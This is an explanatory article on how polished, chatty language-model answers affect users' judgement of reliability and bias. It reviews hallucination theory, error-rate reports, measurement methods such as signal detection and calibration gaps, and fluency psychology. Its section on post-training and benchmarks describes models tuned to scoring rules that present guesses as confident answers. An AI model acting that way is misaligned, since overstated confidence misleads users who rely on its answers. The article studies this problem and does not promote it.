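# How conversational fluency affects users' judgement of language models' reliability and bias

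## What fluency is and why it does not show that an answer is true

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. People use chat services that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to look up facts, draft documents and get advice on health or money. The answers are almost always grammatical and orderly, but their content is sometimes false or slanted, and the wording often doesn't show when. Psychologists, communication researchers and computer scientists have therefore asked whether good prose leads people to think a model is more accurate or more even-handed than it is.

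Reliability here means how often a model's answers are right. Bias means systematic unequal treatment of groups of people, or a consistent slant towards one view. A model could get every date and dosage right but still suggest different careers to a man and a woman with the same record, or it could treat everyone alike but be wrong half the time.

### Four properties that usually arrive together

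Fluency is how smooth, grammatical and well organised a text is, regardless of whether it is true. Processing fluency, a term from psychology, is how easily a reader takes in a text. Conversational style covers the features that make output feel like talking with a person, such as turn-taking, direct address and a friendly tone. An encyclopedia article is fluent without being conversational, and a hurried text message from a friend is often the reverse.

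Human-likeness is the degree to which users perceive a system as having human traits. It depends on the user as well as the text, so two people can read the same reply and disagree about how human it seems. Expressed confidence is how sure the wording sounds. For example, "it is Saturn" expresses more confidence than "it may be Saturn, but check".

Suppose someone asks which planet in the solar system has the shortest day. The right answer is Jupiter, which turns once in just under ten hours. Below are three wordings of the same made-up wrong answer.

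| Presentation | Wording |
|---|---|
| Clumsy | "Planet what have most short day is Saturn, it turning one time in ten and half hour about." |
| Polished | "Saturn has the shortest day of any planet in the solar system. It completes one rotation in about ten and a half hours." |
| Polished and chatty | "Great question! The planet with the shortest day is Saturn, which spins all the way round in about ten and a half hours. Shall I show you how the others compare?" |

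All three versions in the table contain the same two claims, a rotation time that is about right and a ranking that is wrong. An editor could turn the clumsy version into the polished one without knowing any astronomy, so the polish is not evidence that the astronomy is correct. The three versions also express about the same level of confidence. Adding "I think" to any row would change only the confidence it expresses.

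### ELIZA

A much older program, ELIZA, created an impression of understanding with simple text rules and no store of facts about the world. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords, swapped the pronouns and put the user's words into a stock reply. If the user mentioned their mother, ELIZA might ask to hear more about their family. If it found no keyword, it gave a neutral prompt to continue.

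Users credited ELIZA with understanding anyway. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. These are anecdotes, and nobody counted how many users had the same impression, but they help distinguish the four properties. ELIZA's sentences were grammatical mostly because Weizenbaum had written the templates, and they asserted almost nothing, so the program could hardly be wrong. Conversational style alone seems to have created most of the impression that it understood.

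When discussing an earlier program that played five-in-a-row, Weizenbaum proposed measuring the success of an "artificially intelligent" program by multiplying the percentage of observers it fools by how long they take to catch on. Unlike ELIZA, a modern language model makes thousands of factual claims, so the time people take to catch on starts to matter.

### How a model learns to write

Training begins with a very large collection of text. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the training data for the GPT-5.2 models only in broad terms, as public material from the internet, material from third parties, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate.

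Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values. It takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the values slightly to make that token more probable. After enough rounds, the model can write by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Engineers call this stage pretraining and its product a base model.

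The training procedure never checks whether a sentence is true. Models learn grammar well because almost every sentence in the training text is evidence about grammar. Even so, the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it, regularly produced ungrammatical sentences. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of "She lost it and was completely out of", where a model that uses only "out of" has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Models that use more of the preceding text avoid this problem.

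But a model can get arbitrary facts wrong even when its answer is well formed. The same researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, each in exactly the format they had requested, but the real date is in autumn. A false or invented statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why pretraining produces hallucinations even from error-free data.

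Their argument turns writing into a sorting task. Take a test set made half of valid statements and half of plausible false ones. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of false ones, and write |*V*| and |*E*| for their sizes. Now use the model as a sorter, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Then:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

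The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements really occur. Ordinary pretraining keeps it small. The factor of two arises because each false statement the sorter accepts makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test set, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. For any one person there are 364 wrong birthdays, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small too. A model that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones will therefore write false ones.

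Kalai and colleagues relate the number of facts a base model gets wrong to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and large models seldom get it wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample had missed.

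Some errors come from a model's limitations rather than from missing data. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. A better model can therefore fix errors in spelling, grammar and counting, but it cannot recover a birthday that its data never contained. This is the main reason to expect fluency to improve faster than accuracy.

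### How further training makes an assistant

A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore put it through post-training, which usually starts with example conversations and then moves to preference training. In preference training, they adjust the model toward answers that get high ratings from people or from a model that predicts people's ratings. Much of the turn-taking and friendly tone comes from post-training.

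Post-training also reduces some falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, according to Kalai and colleagues. But *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) points out that raters' preferences are only a proxy for truth. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that raters often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones.

The way models are graded also encourages them to guess. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that developers tune for such tests will present guesses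 as confident answers, as students do in exams.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes discouraging guesses by stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, so guessing raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds 90%.

Post-training can also weaken the link between a model's probabilities and its accuracy. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. Options it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time, but calibration was worse afterwards. The confidence expressed in a model's wording is an even less direct sign of accuracy, because the model can write "certainly" whatever its probabilities were.

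Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated in principle. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a system would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Both results can be true, because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the true answer as hallucination, which would seem to include an honest "I don't know". A definition that excludes such replies is more useful to someone relying on the answer, because admitting ignorance does not mislead them.

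### How the training data add to the trouble

Real collections of text contain many mistakes, and models reproduce some of them. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, lists missing topics, systemic bias and uneven quality among the weaknesses of training data, and notes that models do better on subjects with plenty of good sources and firm expert agreement. Web access does not remove the problem. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, which writes summaries above search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

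A model can learn bias from its training text in the same way that it learns grammar. If the text describes engineers as men far more often than as women, a model that fits it closely will give "he" a higher probability than "she" after "the engineer said that". This can happen even if every sentence in the training text is true, and the resulting answer may contain no false sentence either. Training data can also distort how a model handles text that the user supplies. Work covered in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that models may accept a conclusion because it appears in their training data, rather than because the user's text supports it.

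### How often current models err

How often a fluent model is wrong depends heavily on the questions. In December 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a second language model, with web access, look for factual errors. According to the news site Aigazine, 0.8% of claims made by the version that reasons before answering were incorrect, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. These figures are compatible because a response can contain many claims. If it makes ten, and each has a 0.8% chance of being wrong independently of the rest, the chance of at least one error is nearly 8%. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the grader was itself a language model.

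GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI reports that it makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. These conversations are deliberately hard cases, and OpenAI warns that the results do not represent everyday error rates.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, and found that OpenAI had changed them to 2% and 9.4% and then back again. Two Stanford researchers told her that the company had published barely any details of the test. The test may not measure factual accuracy at all. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the figures as an internal fabrication benchmark and describes a threefold drop in false claims by the model about its own capabilities, which is about the ratio between 12.2%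 and 4.2%.

Outside testers who chose specialist subjects got much worse results. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reported research in which major models failed to answer 57% of financial questions correctly. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, described a test of five chatbots in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic", which does not necessarily mean false. Neither figure estimates how often chatbots get ordinary requests wrong.

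*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (Full Fact, 2026) describes a test in which staff at the British fact-checking charity put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive civic questions. Instead, chatbots made less obvious errors, such as giving outdated figures as current or presenting a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. In a separate exercise, the charity asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several models repeated misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction.

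Someone who finds more than half of a tool's answers wrong soon learns to check everything. But when only 5.8% of responses contain a major error, or about one in 17, a user who checks at random will confirm some sixteen sound responses for each bad one. The bad one would stand out more if it were clumsily written. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* quotes Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of an AI company, who calls these systems "plausibility engines" rather than truth engines. The article also raises the possibility that people will stop checking once the answers are right often enough. It mentions a book on how AI reshapes reality in which The New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations, so specialists miss errors too. None of this proves that readers miss errors because the writing is polished. Haste or misplaced trust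 in the machine might explain it just as well, and Shao in 2025 still called the persuasive power of fluent hallucinations speculative and in need of testing.

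## How researchers measure users' judgement of fluent answers

To find out whether fluency makes readers miss an error, researchers have to compare a fluent answer with a clumsy one, since readers might miss the error in both. They also have to decide what counts as missing an error, and the measures they use for this often give different results.

### The ideal experiment

For the question about the planet with the shortest day, an experimenter could write four answers: clumsy and polished versions of the correct answer, Jupiter, and clumsy and polished versions of a wrong answer, Saturn. Both versions of each answer make the same claims. Psychologists call this a factorial design because it includes every combination of the two factors, wording and correctness. If the experimenter uses many such questions and randomly assigns readers to versions, a consistent difference in how readers judge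 clumsy and polished answers can only come from the wording.

A reader who saw two versions of the answer to the same question could guess what the experiment was testing, so researchers rotate the versions across readers so that each person sees only one. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) used this kind of rotation, called a Latin square, to show 560 people a mix of genuine answers, answers with minor hallucinations and answers with major ones. That experiment varied access to web search results, not wording, but the same method would work for fluency.

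Suppose readers believe 70% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones when the wording is clumsy. If polished wording raises these figures to 80% and 50%, it has a main effect, which means readers believe polished answers more whether or not they are right. If it instead leaves belief in right answers at 70% and raises belief in wrong ones to 60%, there is an interaction, because the effect of wording depends on whether the answer is right. Only this second result would show that polish hides errors in particular. The interaction could also run the other way, because a mistake may be easier to spot in a clear sentence than in a muddled one.

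Researchers cannot distinguish these outcomes by testing only wrong answers. A Radboud University experiment examined polish and factual errors, but much of the other evidence comes from studies that varied something else, such as length or expressed confidence.

### Ratings of credibility and trust

The cheapest way to measure users' judgement is a questionnaire. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), a set of studies on synthetic video, used a common credibility scale by Appelman and Sundar. Participants rate from 1 to 7 how well the words "accurate", "authentic" and "believable" describe a message, and the score is the average. The studies also measured processing fluency with a slider from 0 (difficult) to 100 (easy). An experimenter can use the slider to check that readers find the polished version of an answer easier to take in.

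People are not very good at rating one quality of a text separately from the others. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three academics score chatbot answers on a long list of criteria. The evaluators confused correctness with depth, and relevance with consistency, and tended to reward long answers with many references even when the references were poor. The study had very few evaluators, and two analysts on the same team decided what counted as confusion. But if the finding holds more widely, "accuracy" scores in fluency research would partly measure the polish that the experimenter had added.

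Trust questionnaires measure trust in the system rather than in the message, and they predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's trust scores correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed an AI system's advice, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation. A person's general tendency to trust seems even less useful, as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies found it did not predict reliance at all.

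In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology undergraduates discussed five two-option reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a given answer. For some students, the model argued for the wrong option on the first four questions, and the students saw the correct answer after each conversation. These students later rated their willingness to follow its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them adopted its answer to the fifth question.

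Some of the 61% would have switched anyway, because the researchers had chosen a fifth question that each student felt unsure about. They estimated that about 40% of students would change their answer by chance. The difference is still hard to justify, because when an adviser has been wrong on all four previous two-option questions, students have good reason to pick the option it didn't recommend.

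Trust and reliance can differ for several reasons. People answering a questionnaire rate a system as a whole, but their reliance on it depends on the question at hand and how sure they already are of the answer. They may also rely on a system they distrust because they lack a better source. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews in which students called AI unreliable, citing hallucinations and weak mathematics, but relied on it more than on human experts. The paper attributes this largely to social barriers to asking a person.

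The opposite mismatch can also occur, where users report a difference in reliability but don't act on it. When Jones and colleagues repeated their experiment without showing the correct answers, students followed the always-wrong assistant on 89% of final questions and the always-right one on 90%. Yet in the questionnaire, they said that the always-right assistant made fewer mistakes.

### Records of what people do

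To measure reliance directly, researchers usually ask people to answer a question alone, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise their own. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and found that 20 used this procedure. It lets researchers count how often people kept a right answer when the AI was wrong, and how often they dropped a wrong answer when the AI was right. A simple count of how often people's final answers matched the AI's would include people who had chosen the same answer before seeing it.

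In this procedure, participants commit to an answer before they see the chatbot's, which may make them harder to sway than the many people who consult a chatbot because they have no answer yet. Researchers also can't tell from adoption alone whether a person accepted a wrong answer because it convinced them or because they didn't care.

Another method is to ask readers to mark whatever looks wrong. This most directly tests whether polished writing hides errors, but the instruction makes readers more alert, so they probably catch more errors than they would in ordinary use. Researchers also have to count the correct statements that readers wrongly mark, because a reader who flags everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test that scores only the errors caught rewards readers for being suspicious.

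Chat logs avoid the artificial setting of an experiment. Anthropic has studied its own logs. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and users' next messages from two public collections. A language model labelled whether the user accepted the answer, asked for support or disputed it. When the answer contained something checkable and the user engaged with it, 28.7% of replies asked for support or disputed it.

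That figure doesn't measure how many answers people checked, because the logs don't record clicks on sources or searches in another window. A user who verified a claim elsewhere and then carried on counts as accepting it. Biswas and Lin also did not establish which answers were wrong, so a low rate of objections could mean that users were credulous or that the answers were good. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the model's "checking" or "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

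### Telling poor discrimination from reluctance to object

A reader may miss errors because right and wrong answers look alike, or because the reader needs a lot of evidence before objecting to anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every answer arouses some amount of suspicion, that wrong answers arouse more on average, and that the reader objects when suspicion passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

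d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Here *H* is the share of wrong answers the reader flags, and *F* is the share of right answers the reader flags. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

Sensitivity, d', is zero when the reader flags right and wrong answers equally often, and it grows as the reader gets better at telling them apart. The criterion, c, rises as the reader becomes less willing to flag answers. It is zero when the share of wrong answers the reader accepts equals the share of right answers they flag.

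Now imagine a reader who judges 40 wrong and 60 right answers in plain wording, and then a matching set in polished wording.

| | Plain wording | Polished wording |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, out of 40 | 24 (*H* = 60%) | 16 (*H* = 40%) |
| Right answers flagged, out of 60 | 6 (*F* = 10%) | 2 (*F* = 3.3%) |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 | −0.25 + 1.83 = 1.58 |
| Criterion, c | 0.51 | 1.04 |

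The reader tells right answers from wrong ones about equally well whether they are polished or plain, but flags far fewer of the polished ones. As a result, the reader misses 24 errors in the polished answers, compared with 16 in the plain ones. The flags on polished answers are slightly more accurate, with 16 of 18 correct compared with 24 of 30. An experimenter who counted only the errors caught would wrongly conclude that polish made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

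Percentages can misleadingly suggest an interaction even when the experimenter counts flags on both wrong and right answers. Flags on wrong answers fall by 20 percentage points and flags on right answers by less than seven, but the reader flagged only 10% of right answers to begin with, so that figure had little room to fall. When converted to *z*-scores, the two drops are nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.55. A change in d' is therefore a safer test of whether polish hides errors in particular than a difference in percentages.

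One reader's d' is also sensitive to small changes in the number of flags. It would have been 1.39 if the reader had flagged three polished right answers instead of two, and infinite if the reader had flagged none. Researchers usually address this by adding half a flag to each count and one to each total, so that none out of 60 becomes 0.5 out of 61, and by collecting data from many readers.

In the doctoral dissertation *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, Flores Cruz (2026) asked people to spot inconsistencies in AI-written passages shown at different speeds. People who read at 100 words per minute caught more inconsistencies than those who read at 600. Flores Cruz interprets this as a sign that slower presentation improved detection, but the slower readers were only more willing to report inconsistencies. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell inconsistent text from consistent text,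 did not differ from that of the faster readers.

A high criterion can be reasonable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best criterion, which depends on how common errors are and how harmful it is to miss one or raise a false alarm. If both mistakes are equally harmful, a reader facing GPT-5.2's rate of one major error in about 17 responses should object only when the signs of trouble are about 16 times as likely in a bad response as in a good one. Participants in an experiment where half the answers are wrong should be much more suspicious, and those who keep their everyday habits will look gullible.

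Fluency might make readers more reluctant to object, or it might make every answer seem a little less suspicious. The formulas also can't show which, because both effects would produce the same pattern of flags.

### The calibration gap

Flags are binary, whereas confidence ratings also record how sure the reader is. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that researchers can treat each level of confidence as a separate threshold and combine the thresholds into a measure of sensitivity, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Unlike d', the AUC doesn't assume that suspicion varies equally for right and wrong answers.

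Confidence ratings also reveal calibration. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes this skill, knowing how often errors occur, from knowing which answers contain them. Someone who gives every answer a 60% chance of being correct, when the model is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers to doubt.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used calibration and AUC to compare people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. They call the difference in calibration the calibration gap and the difference in AUC the discrimination gap. The paper later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

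The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each 40 questions. Some people saw multiple-choice questions from subjects such as high-school physics and world history, with answers by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions with short answers by a version of GPT-4o. Each answer came with the model's explanation, and participants estimated the probability that the answer was right. They never saw the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured this confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the options. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

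To score calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. The calibration error is the average size of the gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each band. If people's confidence averaged 90% in a band where 60% of answers were right, the gap for that band would be 0.3.

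| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, wording matched to model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: people, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: people, wording matched to model's confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

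With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.59, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.3 under the equal-variation assumption, far below that of the imaginary reader above. On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated the models. The calibration gap for GPT-4o was only 0.024, but the discrimination gap was as wide as for the older models.

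A further experiment varied the confidence that explanations expressed (low, medium or high) and their length (long, short or only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]"). The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. People's confidence closely followed the wording, rising as it went from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure".

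Users' confidence also rose with the length of the explanation. The data were 25 times as probable if long explanations inspired more confidence than short ones than if length made no difference, and the evidence that short explanations inspired more confidence than bare statements was stronger still. But the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the evidence favoured no real difference between them. In signal detection terms, length made people more willing to believe an answer without improving their sensitivity.

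The researchers then estimated what would happen if a model's wording reflected its real confidence. They kept only the ratings for which wording and confidence matched, and both calibration and discrimination improved. This simulation overstates the improvement because they chose the cut-off points that gave the best scores on the same data. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 and the calibration error was 0.203, which are smaller but still clear improvements. Results were similar when another 81 people saw explanations that the models had rewritten to be less formulaic.

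These results do not show that fluency caused the overestimation, because every explanation was fluent and there were no clumsy versions for comparison. The length comparison comes closest to testing the effect of fluency, but the longer explanations also contained more reasons.

### How experiments differ from ordinary use

Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues read a fixed text and could not reply to it. This let the experimenters control the wording, but it left untested whether follow-up questions would expose a weak answer or make it more convincing. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues had GPT-4.5 argue against answers that students had got right and were very sure of. After a live chat, 42% of students adopted the wrong answer, compared with 17% after a one-line hint. The hint gave no reasons, so the difference might be due to the arguments rather than the conversation.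 A fairer test would compare the chat with a static page containing the same arguments.

Errors that researchers invent may also differ from the ones models make. GPT-4.5 was told to argue for falsehoods and allowed to make things up, whereas an ordinary hallucination comes from a model that is trying to answer the question. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a work test in which the model refused to state a falsehood about the material, so the developers used code to insert errors into its drafts. They based these errors on types that are common in machine-written summaries, but a sentence inserted by code may fit its surroundings less smoothly than a model's own mistake, which could make it easier to spot. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven simulated the AI altogether. Steyvers and colleagues avoided the problem by using the models'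 real answers, both right and wrong.

But their participants knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, people went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review also used lay participants. But polished wording can't hide an error from someone who would never have noticed it. If d' is already close to zero with clumsy wording, polish can barely lower it, and the experiment can only detect a change in the criterion. Polish might still hide errors from people who know enough to catch them, but that effect wouldn't show up in a study of novices.

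Finally, it is hard to change an answer's fluency without also changing its length or content. Chatbots that write more smoothly often write more. When Oliveira and colleagues asked four chatbots about passengers' rights on a delayed bus, the answers ranged from 386 to 1,551 words. Asking a model to rewrite its answer can also change the content. One explanation in the study by Steyvers and colleagues was meant to express doubt about answer A, which was correct, but ended by giving D as the correct answer. Experimenters therefore have to compare the two versions claim by claim, keep them to a similar length, and check that readers find the polished one easier to read.

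## Why readers take smooth prose as a sign of truth

An experiment could find that readers believe polished answers more than clumsy ones without explaining why. Readers may mistake ease of reading for a sign of truth. They may treat a chatbot as they would a helpful person, or believe it because it is a machine and seems impartial. They may also assume that people who write well usually know what they are talking about, a rule that was once fairly reliable.

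### Ease of reading

Psychologists first linked ease to belief by studying repetition. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes a 1977 experiment in which people rated statements such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). In a second session they rated 40 statements, and gave higher ratings to the half repeated from the first session than to the new ones. Psychologists call this the truth effect. It also occurs when people don't recognise the repeated statement, so they can't simply be reasoning that they have heard it before. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a sentence easier to take in, which psychologists call processing fluency, and that readers who don't know where the ease comes from treat it as a sign of truth.

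If that explanation is right, even a new sentence should seem truer when it is easier to read. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some were printed in blue or red, which stood out against the white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true at the rate expected from guessing, and the easier ones significantly more often. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues put the average effect of repetition at 0.49.

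Later attempts to repeat the colour result have had mixed success. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate trivia statements on a six-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". They varied the contrast between text and background, and whether people had already seen a paraphrase of the statement.

| Average truth rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
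|---|---|---|
| High contrast | 4.36 | 4.32 |
| Low contrast | 4.26 | 4.08 |
| Familiar content | 4.52 | 4.61 |
| New content | 4.09 | 3.79 |

Contrast made a difference both times, but familiar content mattered several times as much. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) found no effect of contrast in two online studies, although people read the high-contrast statements faster. They then combined their data with published studies and concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

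The colour experiments are therefore weak support for claims about chatbots, whose good and bad answers appear in the same black text. The evidence on wording, which does vary between answers, supports the fluency account a little better. Reber and Unkelbach cite an experiment in which people found a saying more believable when it rhymed ("birds of a feather flock together") than when it didn't ("birds of a feather flock conjointly").

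Zhang and Schwarz (2020), in *Truth from familiar turns of phrase*, studied wording closer to ordinary prose. In about six billion words of online news and magazine text, they found that "more than" and "over" tend to precede large numbers, while "less than" and "under" tend to precede small ones. They then wrote claims that followed or broke this pattern, such as "More than 80% of the mass in our solar system is composed of gases" and the same sentence with "less than".

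These two sentences make different claims, so the researchers needed a number at which both would seem equally likely. They asked 29 people to estimate each percentage and used the median, the value with half the estimates on either side. If only content mattered, about half of readers should accept each version. But the 329 people in the main experiment were more likely to accept claims that followed the usual pattern. Medians from 29 people are imprecise, and the researchers picked the statements with the most extreme medians. That choice should have worked against the result, because an estimate chosen for being unusually high is probably a bit too high, which makes "more than" harder to accept.

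In a further experiment, participants knew that the number was arbitrary and came from their own zip code. Familiar word combinations still seemed truer, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on readers believing that a knowledgeable author chose the words. A language model learns to predict which words usually follow others, so it should readily produce familiar combinations. The finding is therefore relevant to chatbots, although Zhang and Schwarz tested single sentences about facts that most people could only guess at, not several paragraphs of machine-written advice.

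The fluency account also suggests that text that is harder to read might make people more careful. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, people caught this mistake more often when the question was in a hard-to-read font. But the font also made them less likely to correctly answer a question that contained no mistake. They seem to have relied less on their first thought, right or wrong, so the font may have increased their willingness to object more than their ability to detect errors.

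Hard-to-read text may not reliably make people think more carefully. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015) combined the results of an experiment that had reported a benefit from hard-to-read fonts with those of 16 attempts to repeat it. The fonts slowed people down slightly but did not help them solve the problems. A chatbot that wrote badly on purpose would probably annoy users without making them more careful.

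### Habits from human conversation

Social-response theory concerns the source of a message rather than the message itself and, unlike processing fluency, applies even when the text is no easier to read. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon set out the theory in a 2000 review of experiments, where they argued that people apply social rules to computers without thinking. A few human cues, such as words on a screen and turn-taking, are enough to trigger a habit that people learned with other people.

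In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They rated it more favourably when they answered on that same computer than when they used a different computer or a paper form. People are also kinder about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion. Participants denied that they would ever be polite to a machine, so the habit doesn't require a belief that the machine has feelings. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA, so her reaction to it fits the same pattern.

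Listeners generally assume that speakers believe what they say, and conversation would hardly work otherwise. A reader who carries that assumption over to a chatbot will take "Saturn has the shortest day" as somebody's considered view. Chat features should strengthen the assumption, which would lead readers to trust a friendly, turn-taking chatbot more than a plain page with the same content.

### Beliefs about machines

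S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher, proposed that people also have a rule of thumb about machines, the machine heuristic, which holds that machines follow fixed procedures and have no feelings or interests of their own, so their output is more objective and accurate than a person's. In 2019, Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested the related belief that machines are safer with personal information. They had 160 people book a flight through an automated agent or a human one. People were more willing to give their credit card details to the automated agent, especially if they already believed in the rule.

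Human-like touches such as jokes and direct address should increase trust in a chatbot if people trust it because it feels like a person, but if they trust it because it is a machine, the same touches may make it seem less objective. Both effects could occur at once and cancel out, so finding no change in overall trust wouldn't rule out either explanation. Researchers would need to measure separately how objective and how human the chatbot seemed.

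The machine heuristic also has a negative form, the belief that machines lack human intuition and flexibility. This belief is presumably stronger for marriage advice than for currency conversion. It might help explain why German adults in one experiment rated a human scientist as more objective than a chatbot giving the same advice.

| Change to the answer | Processing fluency | Social response | Machine heuristic |
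|---|---|---|---|
| Smoother wording, same tone | Belief rises | Little change | Little change |
| Friendlier, chattier tone | Belief rises only if reading gets easier | Trust rises | Trust may fall |
| Same text, but labelled as a machine's instead of a person's | No change | Little change if the human cues remain | Trust rises, or falls if the task seems to need intuition |

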